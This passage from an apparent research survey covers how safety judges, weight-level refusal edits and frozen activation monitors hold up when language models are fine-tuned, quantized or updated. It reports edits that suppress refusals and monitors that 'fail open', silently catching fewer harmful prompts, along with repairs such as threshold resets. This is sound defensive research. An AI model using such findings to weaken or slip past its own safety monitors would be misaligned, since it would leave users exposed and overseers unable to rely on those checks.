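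Other research also found automated safety judges unreliable. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same requests for professional advice and automated decisions. Gemma-3-27B rated 13% of the requests safe, while Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% safe. The judges were more consistent on overt harms such as violence.

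An apologetic tone can also mislead judges, which matters for a patch that encourages refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. Han and Takahashi give examples of similar errors in their data. In one, the majority label changed from acceptance to refusal after patching, although both answers began by agreeing that the malware was possible.

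Counting standard refusal phrases instead of using judges gave SDA a Safety gain of 1.2 points on the small Llama models, 3.3 on the small Qwen models, 5.2 on the 8B models and 13.3 on the 27B models. This supports the claim that the patch increases refusals, but a phrase count doesn't show whether harmful instructions follow the refusal phrase. Garbled text is unlikely to explain the gain on the small Llama models, since the share of visibly garbled answers rose only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

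SDA's lead of 2.6 Safety points over RESTA is too small to matter, because changing the judge can remove the whole gain. SafetyLock's side effects are more credible because its score also fell sharply on the General axis, where the judges had correct answers to compare with.

The safety tests also used fixed prompts. Han and Takahashi did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model, or operators who replace the audit's standard instructions with their own.

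## Steering written into the weights, then fine-tuned

The repairs described so far start with a fine-tuned model. A developer who releases open weights may prefer to install the safety module first and let customers train on top of it. Customers then don't need to find or attach the module themselves, but the developer can't control what their training does to it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering directions into the weights of five chat models, fine-tuned the edited models, and checked whether the steered behaviour was still there. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning first and then writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights, as with SDA.

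### Why a constant offset does not fit

To strengthen a direction permanently, Glass and colleagues use the same formula as SDA:

W′ = W + a d(dᵀW)

Here d is the steering direction and a is the strength. The edit only amplifies the matrix's existing output along d, so it can strengthen a behaviour the model already has but can't create a new one. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA change as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

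Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the input. No change to a matrix can do this, because a matrix always turns an input of zeros into an output of zeros. A developer could store the vector in a bias, which a layer adds regardless of its input, but Llama-style models have no biases at these points.

### Two edits on five models

Glass and colleagues used three Llama models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit strengthened a direction for brief answers. The other suppressed refusals, which makes a model less safe. They chose refusal because earlier researchers had studied it closely and refusals are easy to count.

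They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two separate runs, one using supervised fine-tuning and the other reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a second model scored them. Five models, two edits and two kinds of training made 20 runs.

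The researchers measured refusals on 100 harmful prompts and the length of answers to 300 prompts that asked for a brief summary. Their preservation score is the share of the edit's effect that remains after training:

preservation = (original − after fine-tuning) / (original − edited)

Llama-3.2-3B originally refused 97% of the harmful prompts. It refused 8% after the edit and 63% after supervised fine-tuning, so its score is (97 − 63) / (97 − 8), or 38%. A score of 0% means the behaviour returned to its original level, and a score above 100% means it moved further in the direction of the edit.

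| Model | Brevity: supervised | Brevity: reinforcement | Refusal suppression: supervised | Refusal suppression: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 95% | 38% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118% | 109% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 122% | 102% | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 113% | 15% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −3% | 96% | −4% | 89% |
| Mean | 73% | 103% | 31% | 98% |

Both edits survived reinforcement learning almost intact. After supervised fine-tuning, the brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average, but three models kept all of it and two kept little or none. Qwen's score is the less reliable of the two low ones. Its answers averaged only 31 tokens before the edit, so an increase of 10 tokens after training was enough to erase most of the effect.

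The score also doesn't separate the edit's effect from changes that training alone would have caused. To check for such changes, Glass and colleagues put unedited models through some of the same training. Unedited SOLAR's refusal rate rose from 60% to 79% after supervised fine-tuning, while the edited version reached 62%. The edit was therefore still suppressing some refusals, although its preservation score was −4%. Across the five models, the average refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning was 94% without the edit and 61% with it.

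The brevity edit has a reported control only for reinforcement learning, after which answers averaged 96 tokens without the edit and 59 with it. Two of the Llama models gave shorter answers after supervised fine-tuning than with the edit alone, so the training data may itself encourage brevity, and the scores for those models may overstate how well the edit survived.

### Intact edits, changed behaviour

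Fine-tuning left the edits almost intact in the weights, even where their effects on behaviour were lost. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the steering direction before the edit, after it, and after fine-tuning. On average, fine-tuning reversed 0.4% of the edit's change, and no run exceeded 2%. Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect on behaviour but only about 1% of its change to the weights. Across the 20 runs, the correlation between recovery in behaviour and recovery in the weights was 0.23, which is not statistically significant.

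This measure compares overall strengths, so the researchers also checked how much of the fine-tuning change directly opposed the edit. Fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average. It changed the weights along the steering direction about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the new pattern of weights along the steering direction had little in common with the one the edit had altered.

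The percentages are so small partly because fine-tuning changes weights very little. In the runs with supervised training and the refusal edit, the change along the steering direction was about 2% of the original matrices' strength in that direction, so training could have reversed only a few per cent of the edit even if it had moved the weights straight back towards their original values. More surprisingly, such small changes brought back many refusals. An operator who inspected the weights would find the edit about 99% intact in a model where most of its effect had gone, so the only useful check is to test the model's behaviour.

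Glass and colleagues suspect that refusal in the fine-tuned models no longer depends on the edited direction and works through some other mechanism. If so, reapplying the edit would do little, but they did not test this. They measured weights only in the attention and feed-forward matrices that contained the edit, so they can't say where the other mechanism is.

### The case for training pressure

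Glass and colleagues argue that an edit's survival depends on training pressure, meaning how strongly the training rewards the opposite behaviour. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals, or roughly 260 in their training set. These directly oppose the refusal edit, whereas few examples directly oppose brevity. The models had also learned to refuse before the edit, so a few examples may have been enough to restore that behaviour.

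The average scores fit this account, but SOLAR's result counts against it. SOLAR lost all its brevity when fine-tuned on data that contained little to oppose the edit. The two edits also differ in more than the amount of opposing data. A direct test would vary only the number of refusals in the training set, which Glass and colleagues leave to future work.

They also warn against concluding that reinforcement learning preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning runs used a different dataset and gave the models no refusals to copy, so the models could learn only from the low scores their harmful answers received, which is a much sparser signal. The runs also had about 420 updates instead of 1,024, with a learning rate one tenth as high. Any of these differences could explain why the refusal edit kept 98% of its effect after reinforcement learning and 31%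 after supervised fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much the results vary by chance. The researchers repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%, but this was a reinforcement-learning condition in which training had hardly changed the model. Supervised runs may vary more. In the seed experiments by Fraser and colleagues, two runs that differed only in random seed were nine percentage points apart.

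### Edits that add safety

Neither of these edits was a safety module. The models became safer when the refusal edit lost its effect, so the experiment doesn't show how long an edit that strengthens refusals would last. On the training-pressure account, that would depend on how much of the new data trains the model to comply. Ordinary instruction data almost always shows compliance, though with harmless requests, so more than 0.1% of the examples could work against a safety edit. But a safety edit might last longer because it would reinforce what the model had already learned.

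An appendix to *Turning the Spell Around* contains the closest test of such an edit. The paper's method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), also adds a refusal direction to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but the amount it adds depends on the average of the entries in the matrix's output, not on the output's component along that direction.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful prompts refused |
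|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning only | 82.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, then ROSI | 85.5% |
| ROSI, then LoRA fine-tuning | 98.6% |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100.0% |

Installing the ROSI edit before fine-tuning worked much better than adding it afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the edit could raise the refusal rate by only 0.2 points, because the model already refused almost everything. After fine-tuning, the refusal rate was 15.9 points higher with the edit than without it. A refusal rate near 100% can therefore hide how much further training a model can take before it starts to comply. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model that was unusually safe to begin with.

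Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested a related edit on more models. They gave Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B safety training themselves, then added an extra portion of the resulting weight change:

edited weights = aligned weights + α × P × (aligned weights − base weights)

P keeps only the leading directions of the change, six for the Llama model with the most safety training. The edit is a low-rank safety vector, like that in LSSF, but applied before fine-tuning damages the model's safety. The table gives attack success rates on 100 AdvBench prompts after fine-tuning, without and with the edit. All four models had a rate of zero before fine-tuning.

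| Model and number of safety examples | School mathematics | Alpaca | Identity-shifting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69.3% → 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84.3% → 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48.3% → 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 36.6% → 3.3% |

Safety edits can survive full fine-tuning, but the benefit varies widely. On the Llama model with more safety training, the edit cut attack success after fine-tuning on Dolly from 52% to 7%. On Mistral, it made almost no difference after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and in one of the twelve cases the edited model ended up less safe. Math scores changed by about a point or less. The main tests don't measure over-refusal, and making the edit too strong caused the models to produce nonsense.

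Perin and colleagues explain the benefit as a safety margin. They mapped attack success for weights around the Llama model and found that the aligned version sat in a narrow safe region. The edit moved it to a wide, flat area further from the unsafe region, so fine-tuning could move the weights as far as before without making the model comply with harmful requests. This fits the ROSI result, where an edit that barely changed the original model made a large difference later.

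They also found a weight measurement that does track safety, which seems to conflict with the findings of Glass and colleagues. The measurement is the share of the total change from alignment and fine-tuning that lies along the leading safety directions. Among four Llama models with different amounts of safety training, those whose share fell furthest tended to lose the most safety. But four models made with one recipe are too few to show that the measurement would work on an unfamiliar fine-tune.

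*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that an extra safety layer similarly survived further training on harmless data. The layer's scores still largely separated safe prompts from harmful ones, although the boundary had moved.

### Steering again after training

Glass and colleagues recommend that operators steer the model while it runs, where possible, rather than rely on an edit in the weights, because operators can then compute a new direction after each round of fine-tuning. This gives up the main convenience of a built-in module, and a new direction may not be enough.

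In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used each of three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. One method was plain supervised fine-tuning, another added written reasoning to the safety examples, and the third, ORPO, learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept the training settings the same and the data similar, so this is a fairer comparison than the one above between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The refusal directions still differed between methods on all three models.

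Nguyen and colleagues then steered the trained models towards refusal. On Gemma-2-9B trained with reasoning, steering the five layers where the refusal direction was strongest lowered attack success by 18.8 points, while steering the five layers with the most causal influence on refusal lowered it by only 5.8 points. After plain supervised training, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed stable, but the accuracy of the supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a low steering strength and to zero at twice that strength. An operator may therefore need to choose the direction, layers and strength again after further training. Nguyen and colleagues steered the models only after training, so their results don't show whether an edit made before training would have survived it.

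Computing a new direction also requires a model that still reacts differently to harmful requests. *Turning the Spell Around* includes tests on four Dolphin models, fine-tuned by their makers to ignore safety. With directions computed in the usual way, ROSI made three of the four refuse less often, and the one based on Qwen2.5-3B went from refusing 50.0% of harmful prompts to 33.6%. The researchers also tried telling the models to refuse harmful requests while computing the directions, then removing that instruction for the test. With those directions, all four models improved, and the Qwen-based model refused 86.0% of harmful prompts.

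## Activation monitors left in place when the model is updated

An activation monitor can fail after a model update even if the model's answers don't visibly change. To test for this, researchers freeze the monitor and compare its scores on the same prompts before and after the update.

### From a score to an alarm

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained each monitor on 3,200 harmful and harmless prompts. They then scored a separate set of harmless prompts and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reached. With 1,000 harmless prompts, only about ten reach the threshold, so a few unusual prompts can shift it. They therefore redrew the set 1,000 times and averaged the results.

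Google runs monitors of this kind on user-facing versions of Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them. The researchers chose thresholds that minimized a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks, with the most weight on false alarms. They also tested a system with two thresholds, which uses the monitor's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the rest of the prompts to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the monitor or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, also found that linear monitors work well as a first stage.

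If an update raises every monitor score, a two-stage system blocks more harmless prompts or sends more of them to the second stage, which uses more compute. If the update lowers every score, more harmful prompts pass without a second check.

### Ranking after twelve kinds of update

Duan tested whether frozen monitors still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The test used four monitors on each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One detected harmful requests, one detected personal information, and one detected high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. The fourth distinguished XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe lookalikes. Duan calls it the refusal-compliance monitor, although its labels describe the prompts, not the model's answers.

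The twelve updates included five quantization methods, three of which were available only for Qwen. Six more came from three LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safety data and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate file and merged into the weights. The twelfth update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model. With six layers and five training samples per monitor, this made 2,520 test cells, each one combination of these choices.

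| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
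| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Duan attributes the difference to the fact that quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

The evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests, because all 2,520 come from 21 updated models. Merging an adapter also leaves the computation essentially the same, so the merged rows mostly repeat the LoRA rows. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is uneven because the QLoRA adapter used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data. QLoRA's higher failure rate may therefore come partly from its training data rather than from training on a quantized model.

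The four monitors differed almost as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

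These rates understate the risk from fine-tuning because a third of the cases involve quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. Even if all 16 were in the privacy monitor, its AUROC would still have fallen by at least 0.05 in 82% of the fine-tuning cases.

One reason may be that some of the adapters were trained to rewrite text containing personal information, which could directly change the activations that the monitor reads. Duan also suggests that the monitor depends on small details of the text, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad concept like harm. But training on a behaviour doesn't always degrade the monitor for that behaviour, as the safety adapter had little effect on the refusal-compliance monitor.

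That monitor may be less robust than it looks. Bakker and Louizos also trained monitors on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Average AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one, far more than Duan's median of 0.005. Quantization alone lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on the 3B model but made almost no difference on the 7B model. An operator can't assume that a monitor is safe to leave in place because a similar one kept working elsewhere.

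Bakker and Louizos had more success with monitors that describe each prompt by its angular distance from a fixed set of example prompts. The versions that combined activations from several layers lost 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3B model and at most 0.012 on the 7B model.

Duan also trained a model to predict which monitors would fail, using only information available before the update was tested. For an unfamiliar kind of update, the model ranked risks better than simple averages from past updates did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.58. For an unfamiliar host, the difference was small, at 0.67 compared with 0.64. The predictions can help an operator decide which monitors to test first, but Duan warns against using them in place of a test.

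### The signal moves but does not vanish

A monitor can fail because the updated model no longer represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or because it represents that difference in another direction. Duan trained new monitors on the updated activations in 42 cells. In the median cell, the new monitor recovered 98% of the AUROC that the frozen monitor had lost, so the activations still contained the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

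Further training can make a signal easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained classifiers to recognize true statements in successive versions of the open model OLMo-3. Classifiers trained on the later, post-trained versions made fewer errors than those trained on the base model. Shire and Kim likewise found that retraining harm monitors on instruction-tuned versions of base models raised AUROC slightly, by a median of 0.006.

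How far a signal moves is a poor guide to whether the old monitor still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested monitors trained on base models on their instruction-tuned and distilled successors (distillation trains a model on another model's outputs). In the distilled models, the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 30° to 35°, yet AUROC rose or fell by only about 0.01. After a 30° turn, the old direction still picks up 87% of the separation along the new one (cos 30° = 0.87), which helps explain the small change. The effect on AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons.

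*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports much more alarming results from a simulation that added small artificial disturbances to the embeddings a safety classifier read. A shift the paper describes as about 1° cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. Tsatsos's measurements show that real updates can rotate activations much further with little harm, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often monitors fail. However, 72% of the classifier's errors came with high confidence, so an operator can't rely on the classifier's own confidence.

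The stage of training may matter more than the angle. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous October 2026 submission, *Fighting the Drift*, which tracked frozen monitors as OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between frozen and retrained monitors appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

### More false alarms with the same AUROC

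AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it may not reflect changes that matter in use. The median high-stakes monitor in Duan's tests lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of prompts it correctly flagged fell by about 12 percentage points. Duan did not report how the false-positive rate changes when the threshold stays at its old value, but Shire and Kim measured this.

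Shire and Kim used 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters, divided into two groups. The seven updates in the first group all started from a base model, and six of them produced an instruction-tuned model. The second group had four new releases of instruction-tuned models and five individual post-training steps, one of which also started from a base model. They tested two updates from the first group on a second dataset as well, so each group had nine combinations of update and dataset, for 18 in all. Unlike Duan, they averaged activations over the prompt's tokens and chose the best layer for each monitor before the update.

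They say a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half. The table shows eight of the 18 cells. The first four use prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the other four use WildGuardMix.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
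| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to Instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
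| Tulu 3 8B, preference training to final version | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get about 140,000 more false alarms daily. Yet AUROC fell by only 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 cells. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 redrawn sets, so it differs from the ratio of the two average rates given here.

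A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Harmful scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. The AUROC is then 0.92, and the monitor catches 37% of harmful prompts at that threshold.

Now suppose that an update adds 1.3 to every score. The threshold stays at 2.33, which is only 1.03 above the new harmless average:

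false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.3) = 1 − Φ(1.03) ≈ 15%

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The share of harmful prompts caught rises to 83%. AUROC stays at exactly 0.92 because the order of the scores doesn't change. These figures are close to those for the Mistral update.

Real updates can also change the spread. If the harmless scores keep their average but their standard deviation grows by 30%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim therefore modelled each update as

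new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × s₁ / s₀

where μ₀ and s₀ are the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and s₁ are those after it. Over 63 combinations of update and layer in the second group of updates, this formula matched the change in the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for a shift alone. In the 22 cases where the rate changed substantially, the figures were 77% and 41%. The formula explains the change but can't forecast it, because an operator has to run the updated model to get μ₁ and s₁.

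### Which updates moved the threshold

Eight of the nine cells in the first group failed closed. In the second group, two failed closed and one failed open. Starting from a base model may be riskier, but Shire and Kim can't separate this from the effect of prompt format, because they gave the first group raw text and the instruction-tuned models in the second group prompts in their usual chat format. One of the two fail-closed cells in the second group also came from an update that started with a base model, OLMo-2.

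The position that the monitor reads also matters. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging across positions, the monitor failed open after the Llama Instruct update and no longer failed after the OLMo-2 update. They also reselected the layers for this check, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that the update alone doesn't determine the direction of failure.

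When a monitor failed closed, it caught more harmful prompts than before but also raised more false alarms, which an operator would probably notice. Failing open is more dangerous because the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement. After Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, the monitor raised almost no false alarms but caught half as many harmful prompts. Only one case failed this way, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

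Even with thresholds set to a more lenient target of flagging 5% of harmless prompts, five of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. In most of the cells that no longer counted as failures, the share of harmless prompts flagged still rose by more than half.

Updating a model can raise a monitor's false-positive rate more on harmless prompts that look dangerous than on ordinary ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by 17%, but the monitor flagged XSTest's safe prompts about twice as often. After the Mistral base-to-Instruct update, a middle-layer monitor flagged 48% of these safe prompts, up from 5%.

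Safety training can cause a monitor to fail. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate in the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. Training on the safety data moved the average harmless prompt towards the side that the monitor classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, but an operator who repairs a host model with more safety training should check the monitor afterwards.

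The monitors' AUROC fell much less on these LoRA models than in Duan's tests, with a median drop of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. Shire and Kim don't know why, since the models, data and training all differed. Better-built monitors may partly explain the difference. Duan trained each monitor on at most about 600 prompts and tested fixed layers. In updates from base models, Shire and Kim found AUROC drops of up to 0.106 at layers other than the ones they chose, and up to 0.157 when they also used the software's default, weaker penalty on large weights. Building a monitor carefully may help preserve its ranking, but its threshold still became unreliable in these experiments.

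Shire and Kim describe a similar pattern in another anonymous submission, *The Base Case*, which moved monitors between versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B using a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Ranking held up, but the false-positive rate drifted, and it drifted more after updates to a base model than after later updates. According to the paper's title, monitors trained on the base model best withstand later training, but this advantage may apply more to ranking than to the false-positive rate.

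The evidence on quantization is less complete than Duan's results suggest. Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim reported false-positive rates at a frozen threshold after quantization. Shire and Kim cite a third anonymous submission, on compressed models, in which pruning two of every four weights reduced the share of prompts that a frozen monitor flagged. That submission also warns that a monitor can keep its AUROC even when the compressed model has become less likely to refuse.

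### Realigning activations or resetting the threshold

Duan's preferred repair is to translate the new activations back into the old coordinates. An operator runs the same prompts through both versions of the host and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ into an approximation of the old one. The old monitor then reads the translated activation:

score = σ(w · Ah′ + b)

This needs no labels, only the same prompts for both models. Duan tested the repair on 216 cells, of which 111 needed it. It succeeded in all 111, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70.

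That standard is lenient, but the results often far exceeded it. The privacy monitors had an AUROC of 0.855 before the update and lost 0.13 to 0.15 after it. Realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and mismatched prompt pairs made the monitors much worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models correctly.

Shire and Kim tested whether realignment also restores the false-positive rate. Duan's paper does not specify how to fit the matrix, so they used two methods. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalizes large entries, while the Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. They tried both on the nine cells in each group and on nine LoRA fine-tunes. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

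These findings don't contradict Duan's. None of Shire and Kim's monitors had lost enough AUROC to need repair by Duan's standard, and AUROC stayed acceptable after realignment. But the two versions of the host model rarely match perfectly, and a small error in the translated scores can move many harmless prompts across a threshold set at the top 1%. Realignment can also harm ranking. In *Fighting the Drift*, it closed much of the gap to a retrained monitor but sometimes left the monitor worse than the frozen one.

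Resetting the threshold is simpler. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them now reach. This requires no harmful prompts and no change to the monitor's weights. Shire and Kim compared this repair with others on the nine cells in the first group. In the table, 1 means the false-positive rate is exactly on target.

| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ target |
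|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Match the old share of alarms on live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| The same, when the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
| Rescale activations using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 1.01–1.71 |
| Rescale activations using live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.74–24.36 |

Live traffic is convenient but unreliable because an operator doesn't know how much of it is harmful. If harmful requests become more common just as the model changes, matching the old share of alarms raises the threshold too far. In the third row of the table, the monitors caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. Rescaling has a similar weakness because it gives each activation coordinate the average and spread it had in the monitor's training data. Half of the prompts in that data were harmful, which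 is a very different mix from live traffic.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the share of harmful prompts caught. After the Mistral update, the monitor caught 79% of harmful prompts on Aegis 2.0 at the old threshold, with a 15% false-positive rate. At the new threshold it caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. In most other cases, the share stayed close to its pre-update value or rose.

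A new threshold also cannot repair a monitor that ranks prompts badly, because it does not change their scores. An operator who has kept labelled prompts can check AUROC first, realign or retrain the monitor if AUROC has fallen, and then set a new threshold on harmless prompts. Realigning the monitor without resetting the threshold risks the errors that Shire and Kim found. If the operator resets the threshold without checking AUROC, the monitor could still flag the wrong prompts, even if it raises the intended number of alarms.

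The stored prompts can also help decide whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold after the update, for each of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. This count identified 94% of the monitors whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria found only 2% of the failures. The count is sometimes wrong, partly because only about ten of 1,000 prompts should cross the threshold, so a difference of a few can be chance.

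Makers of security software face the same problem when they retrain a detector. Shire and Kim cite a 2026 method by K. Berlin that recalibrates a detector's scores on harmless examples at every release, so customers can keep their existing thresholds. For language models, the harmless examples have to resemble the prompts the service receives. In *The Base Case*, a reset restored the false-positive rate only when the new prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

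## Moving LoRA adapters and task vectors to a new base model

An operator can sometimes keep an old activation monitor by resetting its threshold. This doesn't work for LoRA adapters and safety vectors, because they are changes to particular weights and a new base model has different weights. Several groups have tried to transfer such changes without retraining, in experiments on ordinary skills such as answering science questions or classifying images. A safety adapter has the same mathematical form, so it faces the same obstacles.

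### Why a weight update belongs to one base

Because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, an update made for one can change the wrong units in the other. Suppose a small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. In model A, unit 1 copies x₁ and unit 2 copies x₂. In model B, which somebody trained separately, unit 1 copies x₂ and unit 2 copies x₁. Their outputs are

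model A: 3 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2

model B: 1 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2

Both models compute 3x₁ + x₂. Now suppose that a task needs a stronger response to x₁, and fine-tuning changes model A's output weights from (3, 1) to (5, 1). The update is (2, 0). Adding it to model B gives

(1, 3) + (2, 0) = (3, 3)

so model B now computes 3x₁ + 3x₂. Its response to x₁ is the same as before, and its response to x₂ has tripled. The correct update for model B is (0, 2), which gives 5x₁ + x₂.

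Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, give the general rule. If W₁ holds the weights going into a layer's units and W₂ the weights coming out of them, then for any matrix P that reorders the units, the network with weights

PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ

computes the same function as the original. Pᵀ undoes the reordering before the next layer reads the result. A layer with thousands of units has an enormous number of such orderings, so separately trained models are very unlikely to share one. Real models also differ in more than the order of their units, so reordering can only make them match approximately.

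### A base trained further from the old one

Transfer is easiest when the developer made the new version by continuing to train the old one, because the units then start in the same order. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied two such updates, from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B and from InternLM2-7B to InternLM2.5-7B. They trained LoRA adapters for mathematics on the old and new versions and compared activations inside each layer.

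Activations in the attention parts looked similar in both versions, but those in the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's knowledge, looked different. In many layers, the feed-forward part had opposite effects on activation size in the two versions. The evidence is mainly plots of selected activations, which suggest this pattern but don't measure how much each part changed.

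An adapter trained in the usual way can come to depend on particular feed-forward units in the old model. Gu and colleagues designed Trans-PEFT to prevent this. While the adapter trains on the old model, the method randomly switches off some feed-forward units and sometimes a layer's whole feed-forward output. Switching off that output 20% of the time worked best. The operator then attaches the adapter to the new model without further training.

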